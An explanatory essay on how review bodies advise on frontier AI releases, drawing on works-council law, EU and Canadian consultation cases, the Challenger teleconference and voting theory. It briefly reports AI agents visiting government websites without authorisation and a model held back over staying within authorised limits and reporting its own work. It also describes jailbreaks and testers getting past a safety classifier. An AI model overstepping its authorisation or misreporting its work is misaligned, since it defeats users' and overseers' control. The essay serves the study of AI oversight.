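# Consensus-based review of frontier AI deployments without a binding veto

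## How a frontier model is reviewed before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a number of other companies in the United States, China and Europe build such models. At the larger developers, staff test a new model for dangerous abilities before release. A group of people, called a review body, then examines the results and the proposed deployment, and gives an opinion or a decision on it. Deployment means making a model available to the public, to selected customers or inside the company.

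In a consensus-based review, the reviewers discuss the evidence until none of them maintains an objection. They then send a recommendation to the final authority, which decides whether to deploy the model. This is usually an executive or a team of executives, who may reject the recommendation. In most companies the reviewers cannot stop the release, even though they may know more about the model's dangers than anyone else there.

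Suppose a company has nearly finished a new model and has told its largest customers to expect it in six weeks. The company and its testers' findings are imaginary, but the order of events follows the policies that the large developers publish.

### Training and testing

Engineers train the model on large amounts of text and code, and then train it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Nobody can tell from the training alone what the model will be able to do. A team of employees therefore runs capability evaluations, which in this setting test for abilities that could contribute to severe harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies, and the most common dangers in them are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. An evaluation may be a set of questions that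 biologists helped to write, or a trial that measures how much further novices get with the model's help.

The team compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability that the company has decided in advance requires stronger protection. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that some developers do not release a model that crosses a threshold, while others set a series of thresholds, each requiring stricter protections. It adds that developers often leave out a safety margin for errors in the testing.

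Those errors tend to make a model look less capable than it is. A model that has learned to refuse may fail a test on weapons despite having the knowledge, which a user can later extract by finding wording that gets around the refusal (a jailbreak). Testers try to allow for this by using a version of the model that seldom refuses, giving it tools such as web search, and sometimes training it further on the task. Even then, they may miss some capabilities. OpenAI's policy, in METR's excerpt, treats any single round of such testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

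Most of this evidence comes from the company's own employees, and some comes from outside. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, includes a survey that five developers answered. Four had commissioned independent organisations to test their leading model before release, and the fifth had not. Two companies reported the longest period of continuous access they had given an outside tester. Both periods were between two and three weeks, which is short for a search meant to find unexpected problems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the institute that they have the final say over what they publish about outside tests in their model documentation.

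In the example, the in-house team finds that the model is below the company's threshold for biological weapons but crosses the one for cyberattacks. An outside laboratory spends two weeks with the model and agrees.

By this time the company's own programmers are probably using the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes research, internal deployment and external deployment as successive stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. Companies differ on what must be complete before internal deployment. In the Future of Life Institute survey, one company reported that outside testers finished before broad internal use began, and another that they finished afterwards. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026) argues that people outside a company cannot reliably determine which systems it runs internally, what those systems can do,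 or whether staff follow the stated safety protocols. They may therefore believe that a review took place before anyone used the model when it followed months of internal use.

### Safeguards and the staff report

Once the tests show a dangerous ability, the company needs safeguards, which are measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes safeguards in the model from safeguards in the system around it. Training a model to refuse requests for attack code is a safeguard in the model. Safeguards in the surrounding system include monitoring users for suspicious patterns and running a classifier, a separate program that screens what users ask and what the model answers. The forum describes the field as nascent and documents known limitations of its members' methods.

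Safeguards need their own tests. Ziosi and colleagues describe the standard procedure as a loop in which staff assess the risk, add protections and assess it again. If the remaining risk is still unacceptable, the developer adds more protections, halts the deployment or, if the model is already out, recalls it. This procedure sometimes finds problems. According to OpenAI's documentation for two models of November 2026, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse after tests showed that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI released the models with this change, which in thezvi's judgment only partly fixed the problem.

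The imaginary company adds a classifier to its model to guard against cyberattacks. Its testers spend nine days trying to get past the classifier and succeed. The engineers then repair it. The testers have two days to attack the new version before the report is due, and they fail to break it.

Staff then write up which thresholds the model crossed, what the safeguards are, the evidence that they work, and an estimate of the remaining risk. Some developers present part of this as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Governments, companies and researchers have recommended safety cases. Ziosi and colleagues wonder whether they suit a technology that changes this fast, because engineers devised them for mature systems, and an argument that deals with every known hazard can still give false comfort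 about unknown ones.

Most of the report's writers are employees of the company that wants to release the model. They are not necessarily biased, and they often know the model's faults best, but they choose which tests to run and how much detail to give the reviewers. The model may also change after the last test. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor adjustments between the version of Gemini 3.1 Pro it tested and the one it released, while three other companies said that their tested and released versions were the same.

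### Recommendation, decision and release

The report reaches the review body ten days before the launch date. In the example, the body consists of seven senior employees from the safety, security, legal and product teams. Five find the evidence good enough. The other two distrust the repaired classifier, because testers took nine days to beat the old one and had only two days to test the new one. After some argument, the group settles on a recommendation that all seven can accept: release the model to vetted business customers, watch how they use it for a month, and only then open it to the public.

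A deployment decision covers whether a model is released, how, and on what conditions, and the reviewers can try to change any of these. They can also ask for more tests, but with ten days left, that means asking for a delay.

The recommendation goes to the chief executive, who has the final authority here and must also consider that sales staff have promised a date, customers have made plans around it, and investors are watching, with very large sums at stake. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and its rival Anthropic was days away from a stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Two weeks later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep pace, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote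 of "costly delays", as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Members of a review body read the same news, so they know roughly how much a month's delay would cost before they recommend one.

A committee of the company's board may also review the decision. The Decoder reported in 2024 that senior managers at OpenAI brief such a committee on the safety evaluations of major releases, and that the committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until the company has dealt with the concerns. Directors in this position work mainly from what managers tell them, and the managers rely on a staff report that condenses the test results.

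The company then releases the model and publishes a document, often called a system card or model card, that summarises the evaluations and safeguards. California law requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments before or at release. Outsiders therefore often first see the evidence on release day, when it can no longer affect the launch.

### Why companies set up review bodies, and why most of them advise

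Companies began to publish safety policies of this kind in September 2023. Sixteen companies committed to publishing them at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and by December 2025 twelve policies were public. METR counts nine that include conditions for holding back a deployment. Someone has to judge whether those conditions are met. The engineers who built the model and the product managers who want to release it are not well placed to do so, which is a good part of the case for a separate group of reviewers.

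Legislators have since given companies more reasons to review models before release. Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which commits them to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable, and to assign responsibility for overseeing those risks. California's Senate Bill 53 makes large developers publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. These provisions call for a process and clear responsibilities, but they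 do not tell a company to give its reviewers the power to stop a release.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an internal group review staff reports and make recommendations, but leaves the decision to the company's leadership. Most of the other policy excerpts that METR collected also place final approval with senior executives. Policies can be silent on this point, however, and Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve of them against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

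There are reasonable arguments for keeping reviewers in an advisory role. Executives answer for the whole company, and a panel of specialists in biology or computer security has no special standing to weigh a release's benefits against its dangers. The criteria for judging risk are also poorly defined. Every company in the Stelling study scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. Reviewers with a veto would have to rely heavily on personal judgment, and a mistaken decision could be very expensive. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is this uncertain.

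The same vagueness makes advice easy to set aside, though, because nobody can show that the executive broke a rule. Other high-risk industries rely on independent oversight to help keep commercial pressure from overriding safety, but seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Those scores measure written commitments, so what happens in the meetings may be better or worse than they suggest.

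### The central question

If the imaginary company's chief executive accepts the recommendation, business customers get the model on the promised date and the public gets it a month later. The company will have met the condition that seven people agreed on after discussing the evidence, but that doesn't show that their recommendation caused the public delay. The company may always have meant to start with business customers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone at once.

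The test of any such review is whether different findings would have changed what happened. If the testers had broken the repaired classifier in an afternoon, would the chief executive have delayed the launch? If they had failed to break even the original classifier, would the public have had the model a month sooner? If the answer to both questions is no, the review had no effect on the release, however able its members and however frank the discussion. Approval alone does not settle the question, because a sound process ought to approve a safe model. The lack of a veto does not settle it either, since an executive who takes advice seriously can make an advisory group very powerful.

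The question is hard to answer from outside the company, even when a release visibly stops. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a model it had been preparing to release, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what users had authorised and for how it reported its own work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the delay to concerns voiced by the company's researchers. OpenAI announced the delay the day before its chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to address its annual developer conference. The successor model arrived nearly two months later.

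That is good evidence that test findings can delay a valuable product, but weaker evidence about the influence of review bodies. The company had just disclosed that its agents had gone onto government websites without authorisation, it had paused the training of its most advanced models the week before, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The same findings in a quieter month might have led to a different decision. None of the news reports mentions a recommendation from a review body, so it is unclear whether one persuaded the executives to wait or whether they had already decided when the researchers spoke.

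## Consultation, delay and veto: what makes a review binding

The chief executive in the example could have read the seven reviewers' recommendation, disagreed with it and still opened the model to the public on the promised date without breaking the rules, since the reviewers only advise. If the chief executive had launched without waiting for the recommendation, the public would have had the model on the same day, but the company might have broken its own policy, and in some areas of law a court would cancel the decision.

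So advisers can have an enforceable right to give advice that nobody has to follow. The labels "binding" and "non-binding" don't capture this distinction, so it helps to separate six powers that a review body can hold, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. Many bodies hold several, or different powers on different subjects. German works councils, which employees elect to represent them to the employer, hold nearly every one of these powers on some matter under the Works Constitution Act, in the English text published by the Federal Ministry of Justice.

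### From information to veto

The weakest power is a right to information. The final authority must tell the review body what it plans, but can then go ahead without waiting for an answer. For example, a German employer that is about to hire a senior executive must notify the works council in good time, but has no further duty to it. If the final authority skips this step, the reviewers may never learn of a plan they would have objected to. The stronger powers also depend on information, so German law protects the right to it separately. If an employer supplies financial information late or incompletely and the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides the dispute.

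Consultation requires the final authority to hear the reviewers before it decides, but leaves the decision to that authority. A German employer that plans to change working procedures, "including the use of artificial intelligence", must discuss the plan with the works council early enough for the council's suggestions to affect it. The council may bring in an expert to help it assess the AI. If the council objects, the employer can generally proceed anyway. The penalty for skipping consultation varies with the subject and is severe for dismissals. If the employer gives notice without first consulting the council, the notice is void and the employee keeps the job.

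A right to reasons goes a little further. The final authority can still overrule the reviewers, but it has to explain why, as in "comply or explain". German employers that reject a works council's proposals for protecting jobs must give their reasons, and must do so in writing if the workplace has more than 100 employees. The reasons can be as thin as "We consider the remaining risk acceptable". But a chief executive who has to sign that sentence knows that directors or a judge may one day read it next to the test results. If the authority gives no reasons, the reviewers can complain about the procedure. Whether the decision is then invalid depends on the particular rule.

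A review can also have delaying power, which means the final authority can go ahead only after a set time or once some condition holds. The Dutch *Works Councils Act*, published in English by the country's Social and Economic Council (SER, 2024), makes an employer that decides against its works council's advice wait a month before acting, so that the council has time to go to court. In Germany the delay can last much longer. If the council objects to an ordinary dismissal within a week, on one of five listed grounds, and the employee sues, the employer must keep the employee on until the courts have finally decided. A court can release the employer from this duty earlier, for instance when the council's objection is plainly unfounded.

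The power to delay a deployment is stronger when the model loses its value quickly. OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra ready within about two months of holding that model back, so the power to delay it for six months would have been close to a veto. The strength of a review also depends on what can be done if a company deploys before the review ends. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have already downloaded.

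Under the fifth power, required approval, the final authority needs the review body's consent, though someone can override a refusal. For example, a German employer with more than twenty employees needs the works council's consent to hire or transfer someone. The council can refuse only on one of six grounds, such as a breach of the law or unjustified harm to existing staff. It must refuse in writing within a week, or it is taken to have consented. The employer cannot overrule a refusal but may ask the labour court to replace the missing consent. In urgent cases, the employer may put the person to work in the meantime, but if the council disputes the urgency, the employer has three days to apply to the court. If an employer ignores these rules, the court can order it to undo the hire and, if it defies the order, fine it up to 250 euros a day. A large company could easily afford that fine,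 though few would want to openly defy a court.

Works councils have the most power over a list of subjects that includes working hours, pay methods and devices for monitoring employees. Under what the Act calls co-determination, neither side can settle these matters alone, and if they cannot agree, the conciliation committee decides for both. Because the committee can allow monitoring software over the council's objection, the council's power is approval subject to override, though it may feel like a veto to an employer that wants to install the software tomorrow.

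In both German procedures, the party that wants the change cannot override an objection itself. It has to persuade a court or a committee to do so. Where a chief executive can override the company's own reviewers, "required approval" is little more than consultation. A reader of a safety policy therefore needs to know who can override an objection, as well as whether anyone can.

A review body has a binding veto if nobody else in the same procedure can reverse its refusal. After a refusal, the final authority can drop the plan, or change it and ask again, but it cannot lawfully proceed. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council has this power over the Council's substantive resolutions. None of the works council's powers described here is a binding veto.

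### An enforceable duty to ask for advice

Consultation is often weak compared with a veto, but the final authority can be bound to follow the consultation procedure even though it is free to reject the resulting opinion. The clearest example is a dispute about sweetener.

In March 1979 the European Commission proposed production quotas for isoglucose, a sugar made from cereals. The Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, would make the decision. The treaty required it to consult the European Parliament first, but it was free to reject Parliament's opinion. The Council asked for that opinion by April because the quotas were due to start on 1 July. In May, Parliament voted down a draft opinion and sent the matter back to its agriculture committee. It had no further session planned until a newly elected Parliament met in mid-July. The ministers adopted the quotas on 25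 June without waiting. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 1293/79* (1979) cites the consultation of Parliament in its preamble and acknowledges further down that Parliament had not given an opinion.

Roquette Frères, a French manufacturer, sued over its quota. The European Court of Justice (1980) rejected the company's complaints about the quotas themselves, including that they were unequal and disproportionate, but annulled the regulation that set them. It held that Parliament had to have given its opinion, not just been asked for it. The Council argued that Parliament had made this impossible by its own conduct. The court did not decide whether that could ever be an excuse, because the Council had not tried everything. It could have requested Parliament's urgent procedure or an extra session, and Parliament's leadership had twice pointed out that an extra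 session was possible.

A body with only a right to be consulted can make the final authority wait for its opinion, but it cannot block a decision indefinitely by refusing to give one. In 1995 the court upheld a regulation on tariff preferences that the Council had adopted without Parliament's opinion, because Parliament had failed to cooperate.

The ruling apparently did not change the quotas. Parliament delivered an opinion on 9 February 1981, and a day later the ministers brought the quotas back, with effect from July 1979. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 387/81* (1981) gave Roquette 15,887 tonnes, exactly the quota that the court had annulled, for a period that was already over. The regulation does not record what Parliament advised, and Parliament may have agreed to the quotas, so their return does not show that the second consultation was a sham.

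The ruling probably mattered more for later laws. A firm duty to wait for advice always gives the adviser a little power to delay. When the Council was in a hurry, it now needed Parliament to give its opinion by a certain date, which gave Parliament something to bargain with.

Canadian judges distinguished procedure from outcome more explicitly. The Haida people have claimed title to Haida Gwaii, a group of forested islands off British Columbia, for over a century. The province kept replacing a timber company's licence to log there, despite Haida objections since at least 1994. It argued that it had no legal duty to consult the Haida until they had proved their claim. Proof would take many years, and by then the old cedar forest might be gone. In *Nation Haïda c. C.-B. (Ministre des Forêts)* (2004), the *Haida Nation* case, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the province had a legal duty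 to consult in good faith before the claim was settled, but no duty to reach agreement.

The judges also described what such a duty can require. Where a claim is weak and the possible harm minor, the government may only have to give notice, disclose information and discuss the response. Where the claim is strong and money could not compensate for the damage, it may have to give the group a formal part in the process and explain in writing what effect the group's concerns had. It may also have to change its plan. Claimants must not take unreasonable positions just to stop the government from acting, and the process gives them no veto over how the land is used "pending final proof of the claim". Where a group has already established a right, its consent may be necessary, but by no means always.

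Part of the judgment bears on whether advisers are better off with a power to stop things. The province's side had argued that the Haida should apply for an injunction, a court order that would halt the logging until trial. The Supreme Court of Canada thought this a poor substitute for consultation because an injunction is usually all or nothing, judges tend to weigh jobs and government revenue heavily, and a party that has won one has less reason to compromise. That is a fair point about vetoes in general, but most advisers, unlike the Haida, have no court that can step in if the government only pretends to listen.

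A duty to consult also needs standards for the consultation itself, or the final authority can satisfy it with a phone call. German courts look at what the employer told the works council. According to Mondaq's *Dismissal for health reasons*, a note for employers, an incomplete or inaccurate hearing makes the notice of dismissal ineffective, just as a missing hearing does. An authority could also evade the duty by consulting on one text and adopting another. Under the European court's July 1995 judgment in *Parliament v Council*, the Council has to consult Parliament again if the final text differs in substance from the one Parliament saw, unless Parliament wanted the changes.

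Both rules would matter a good deal in a model review. The imaginary company repaired its classifier shortly before the report was due. Suppose its engineers changed the classifier again after the reviewers had met. Under the European rule, the company would have to check before release whether the system was still the one the reviewers had given their opinion on.

### What a company can bind itself to

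The works councils, Parliament and the Haida could all go to court. The employees who review a frontier model usually have only a company policy. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) considers how far a company can go beyond that. It can set up a board as a separate legal entity and agree by contract to follow its decisions. Even then, nobody can force the company to obey. The worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract, which a company with enough money may accept in order to launch. The contract can also include an override, such as letting the company's directors reverse a decision by the same voting majority the ethics board reached.

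Schuett and colleagues think it is very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to make the decisions of a board inside the company legally binding. Senior managers can also disband such a board at will. If managers skip a promised consultation, the board's members can protest, try to persuade the company's directors, or resign. In 2022, Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its outside ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned.

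Members of an outside board are freer to disagree with management, but they may wait longer for information and know less about how the company works. Schuett and colleagues also expect few companies to accept a board with that much power.

California's Senate Bill 53 allows the state to fine a large developer that violates its own published framework. If that framework clearly commits the company to wait for the reviewers' opinion, the state might be able to enforce the commitment, though the reviewers could not. Much would depend on the wording, and a company can also write the opposite, as OpenAI did when it stated that its internal advisory group cannot "filibuster" a decision.

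### Who decides in practice

All of this concerns formal authority, the right to decide. Someone else may have real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, argue that real authority depends on who has the information.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate consider several projects, some so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. Each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project that benefits the superior most. An uninformed superior accepts the subordinate's proposal if their interests overlap enough to make this better than doing nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The subordinate therefore decides, in effect, when only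 the subordinate is informed, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

Reviewers can settle most decisions even if they have no formal power. In a hypothetical case, if a chief executive can judge a model's test results alone one time in five, and the reviewers can do so nine times in ten, the reviewers' advice settles 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the decisions.

Suppose now that the reviewers have formal authority but see only a summary of the tests, so they can form their own view in only one case in ten. The staff who wrote the summary know the answer in nine cases in ten. The staff's proposal then settles the 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) in which the staff know the answer and the reviewers have no view of their own. The reviewers could reject any proposal, but they rarely know of a reason to.

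In the model, the subordinate investigates until the marginal cost of effort equals (1 − *E*) × *b*, where *E* is the probability that the superior knows the answer and decides anyway, and *b* is the subordinate's gain from getting their preferred project. The higher *E* is, the less the subordinate investigates. Aghion and Tirole describe the resulting trade-off, in which giving subordinates more real authority encourages their initiative but reduces the superior's control. An executive who personally reworks every safety recommendation may find that the recommendations get worse.

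The paper lists several other influences on a subordinate's real authority, including an overloaded superior and an urgent decision. Both are common at frontier AI companies. Urgency helps whoever already has the information, and with ten days to go, that is mainly the staff who ran the tests and wrote the report rather than the reviewers. The reviewers may depend on those staff almost as heavily as the chief executive does.

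The model overstates reviewers' power over a release decision in two ways. First, in the model, nothing happens when nobody knows enough. A company that has promised customers a date is more likely to launch anyway, so reviewers who are merely unsure have less influence than the formula implies. Second, a veto is narrower than the formal authority in the model, because its holder can block a release but cannot choose the alternative, such as a month with business customers only. Even well-informed reviewers need the executive to believe that they want roughly what the company wants. An executive who thinks they would object to any release will discount what they know.

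A review body's real authority is hard to establish without watching it work, but if its rules are in writing, one question about each step is usually enough to identify its formal power.

| Power | What the final authority may do next | Question that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Go ahead without waiting for a reply | Must it tell the reviewers before it acts? |
| Consultation | Go ahead once it has heard the reviewers | Must it wait for their opinion before it decides? |
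| Reasons for an override | Reject the opinion and explain why | Does it owe the reviewers an explanation if it disagrees? |
| Delay | Go ahead later, when the time is up or the condition holds | Can the reviewers' objection alone move the date? |
| Required approval, subject to override | Get the reviewers' consent, or an override from whoever can grant one | If the reviewers refuse, who can still say yes? |
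| Binding veto | Abandon the plan, or change it and ask again | Is it true that nobody in the procedure can reverse a refusal? |

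## Consensus, and what happens when there is none

A review body can use its powers only once its members have settled on an opinion. If the two reviewers who distrusted the repaired classifier had refused to compromise, the result would have depended on how the group turns individual views into an opinion, and on what happens to the model if the group doesn't reach one.

### Votes, silence and the chair's summary

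The most demanding rule is unanimity by vote. Every member answers yes or no to the same question, and the group has an opinion only if all the answers match. A vote also shows the final authority how divided the group is. At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), committees of outside experts vote in public on difficult questions about medicines, though they don't have to be unanimous. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA’s Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) covers 38 of these votes, 17 of them unanimous. In the other 21, the majority averaged 65%, so the agency could see that roughly a third of the experts had not joined it.

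A body reaches consensus when no member maintains an objection, so someone who has doubts, or no view at all, contributes to it by staying silent. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, has a commission of experts that sends recommendations to its council. The commission's rules define consensus as the absence of any formal objection. Under the Authority's *Silence Procedure LTC Virtual Meetings in 2021* (2023), the secretary emailed a final draft to the members, and the commission adopted it "by consensus" if nobody objected within three days, so a member who never opened the email was counted as agreeing. The same document lists 22 reports and recommendations adopted this way between 2020 and 2022.

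In an interview with Novak in *Comment s’arrêtent les décisions collectives ?*, the French sociologist Philippe Urfalino describes the usual way a meeting reaches consensus, which he calls "apparent consensus". After some discussion, a person with authority, often the chair, proposes what seems to be the result. A few members approve, most say nothing, and the proposal becomes the decision. If anyone objects, even very discreetly, the discussion resumes until somebody makes a proposal that nobody contests. Nobody counts opinions, so the group can decide without knowing what most of its members think.

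People often use this procedure without recognising it as a rule. Urfalino cites two political scientists, Steiner and Dorff, who followed a Swiss political party for a year. About a third of the roughly 200 decisions they observed fitted none of their prepared categories, and they eventually called this type "decision by interpretation".

Much then depends on who interprets the discussion. Members can correct the summary if the chair reads it aloud and waits for responses. But a chair who writes it after the meeting and sends it straight to the chief executive is reporting a personal impression of what the group thinks, even though either document may begin with "The group recommends".

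Urfalino found that the French committee that assessed medicines for approval decided by apparent consensus from 1978 until about 2000. Its members thought of their method as unanimity, and contrasted it with voting because they wanted discussion to prevail. The method gave members unequal influence, and some welcomed this, telling Urfalino it was right that a colleague who knew the drug and the disease should have more say in the decision than they did.

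The same deference would make sense in a model review, where a lawyer has little to add on whether a classifier resists attack. But it makes silence hard to interpret. If five of seven reviewers defer to the two who understand the classifier, a recommendation signed by all seven contains the judgment of only two. Urfalino describes consent as ranging from approval someone doesn't care to voice to opposition someone is unable to voice. A member who dislikes a proposal but has no argument the others would accept as valid falls near the opposition end. In a safety review, this could be a tester who has a bad feeling about a system but no data yet.

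Silence can also mean that a member expects to lose. Ministers in the Council of the European Union can adopt many laws by a qualified majority, so no single government can block those laws, but they often do so without a formal vote. According to Novak, who studied these negotiations, governments frequently conceal their disagreement because they don't want to advertise a defeat.

### The default outcome

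Under a true consensus rule, one member can stop the review body from issuing an opinion. Whether this also stops the deployment depends on the default outcome, which is what happens to the model if the body doesn't reach agreement or doesn't answer in time.

Suppose the two sceptical reviewers reject every compromise. If the company releases no model without a recommendation, they block the launch until someone persuades or overrides them. If the launch goes ahead on the planned date unless the group recommends otherwise, the chief executive receives no advice and the public still gets the model on time.

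When the default is release, a consensus rule helps whoever wants to release. If six of seven reviewers want a delay, the seventh can prevent the group from recommending one by continuing to object. The rule protects the default, whatever it is, so a company that wants its reviewers to be a safeguard has to choose the default with that in mind. The German hiring rules, for instance, set a default by counting a works council's silence as consent. A group can also break a deadlock by majority vote or, as at OpenAI, by having an appointed chair settle disagreements.

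The default people follow in practice may differ from the written one. An American drug company cannot market a new medicine until the FDA approves it, so the formal default is no. But RAPS's *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations* quotes a commentator, Kanter, who thought the agency's real question to its advisers was "What is preventing this drug from being approved right now?" Kanter inferred this from the agency's different responses to favourable and unfavourable advice, which suggests but does not prove what its officials were thinking. In an AI company, a launch date that customers already know could similarly lead everyone in the review to look for a reason to stop, even if the policy requires a positive finding of safety.

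### The Challenger teleconference

The best-documented example of such a shift is a telephone conference on the evening before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, took testimony from most of the main participants.

The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had to certify in writing that they were ready to fly. On 27 January, its engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26 degrees Fahrenheit (−3°C). The coldest previous launch had been at 53 degrees (12°C), and hot gas had got past a seal on that flight. The engineers feared that colder, harder rubber would seal too slowly.

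At about 8:45 p.m. they explained this to NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53 degrees. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, was "appalled" by the recommendation but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. At this point the default was still not to launch, and Thiokol's objection was enough to keep the shuttle on the ground.

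Thiokol's staff then left the line to confer. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, had challenged their reading of the data, and one earlier flight counted against it, because gas had also got past a seal at 75 degrees. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with sketches and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. The senior manager present said a management decision was necessary and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and after half an hour Kilminster came back on the line and recommended the launch.

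Boisjoly testified that the engineers ended up having to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund, who had changed sides, similarly said that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they could not. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, explained that such a proof was impossible because some of the seals had held, so nobody could have shown that they would all fail. The engineers had good reasons for doubt, which would have been enough under the usual burden of proof.

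Both men were speaking after a disaster, and Lund had his own decision to explain. Other participants remembered a normal technical argument. Hardy testified that anyone who wanted to speak was free to do so, and Thiokol's senior manager said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at NASA's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The commission did not itself find that NASA had reversed the burden of proof over the O-rings.

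The commission came closer to that finding when it considered the ice on the launch pad. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure that flying was safe. NASA's managers did not take this as a "no", and one later observed that Rockwell had never asked or insisted that they not launch. The commission thought Rockwell's position ambiguous, but it also wrote that NASA appeared to be requiring a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. The ice did not cause the accident, but the exchange shows how much a decision can depend on whether a group needs approval or only the absence of objection, because Rockwell had given neither an approval nor a clear objection.

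The teleconference ended in apparent consensus. After Kilminster had read out the new recommendation, a NASA manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody answered. Boisjoly still opposed the launch, but he felt that he had had his say and that the decision now belonged to management. William Lucas, the director of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, heard about the discussion at five the next morning and understood that the two organisations were unanimous. The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the argument.

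### When unanimity lets more unsafe models through

Suppose the default is no release, and a cautious company requires every reviewer to approve a model before it is released. This rule can stop fewer unsafe models than a majority vote would. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) makes the argument about juries, and it carries over if release corresponds to conviction and an unsafe model to an innocent defendant.

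In a simple example, five reviewers vote on whether to release a model that is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Each studies the evidence alone and gets a good or bad signal, which is right 70% of the time. They vote without talking to each other. Each wants to release the model if it is at least 50% likely to be safe.

If all five reviewers vote according to their signals, an unsafe model passes only when all five are wrong, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. The rule also blocks most safe models, because they pass only when all five reviewers are right (0.7⁵, or 16.8%). Under an honest majority vote, an unsafe model passes when at least three signals are wrong, which happens 16.3% of the time.

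But consider a reviewer with a bad signal who asks when her vote matters. A single no vote blocks release, so hers changes the outcome only if the other four have approved. If they voted honestly, each of them had a good signal. One of those cancels out her bad one, and the remaining three put the odds that the model is safe at (0.7/0.3)³, or nearly 13 to 1, a probability of about 93%. She should therefore approve the model despite her own evidence.

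Her colleagues can work this out too. But if they all approved regardless of their signals, she would learn nothing from four approvals. She would have only her own bad signal, with a 30% chance that the model is safe, so she should vote no. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by voting differently, reviewers with a good signal always approve, and those with a bad signal approve with some probability *s* between 0 and 1.

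A reviewer then approves a safe model with probability 0.7 + 0.3*s* and an unsafe one with probability 0.3 + 0.7*s*. For a reviewer with a bad signal to be willing to vote either way, the four approvals must exactly offset her own evidence:

0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3*s*)⁴ = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7*s*)⁴

The solution is *s* ≈ 0.58. Each reviewer now approves an unsafe model about 71% of the time, and all five do so 17.8% of the time.

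| Who decides, and how | Unsafe model released | Safe model held back |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, following the signal | 30% | 30% |
| Majority of five, honest votes | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| All five must approve, honest votes | 0.24% | 83.2% |
| All five must approve, strategic votes | 17.8% | 48.8% |

With strategic voting, the unanimity rule releases slightly more unsafe models than the majority rule and holds back three times as many safe ones. Overall, the five reviewers are wrong 33% of the time under unanimity, more often than one of them deciding alone. As reviewers are added, the share of unsafe models released under unanimity climbs towards 23%, while under an honest majority vote it falls towards zero. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, a later paper on the same model, uses the term "Jury Paradox" for the result that, under unanimity, the probability of convicting an innocent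 person never shrinks to zero, however large the jury.

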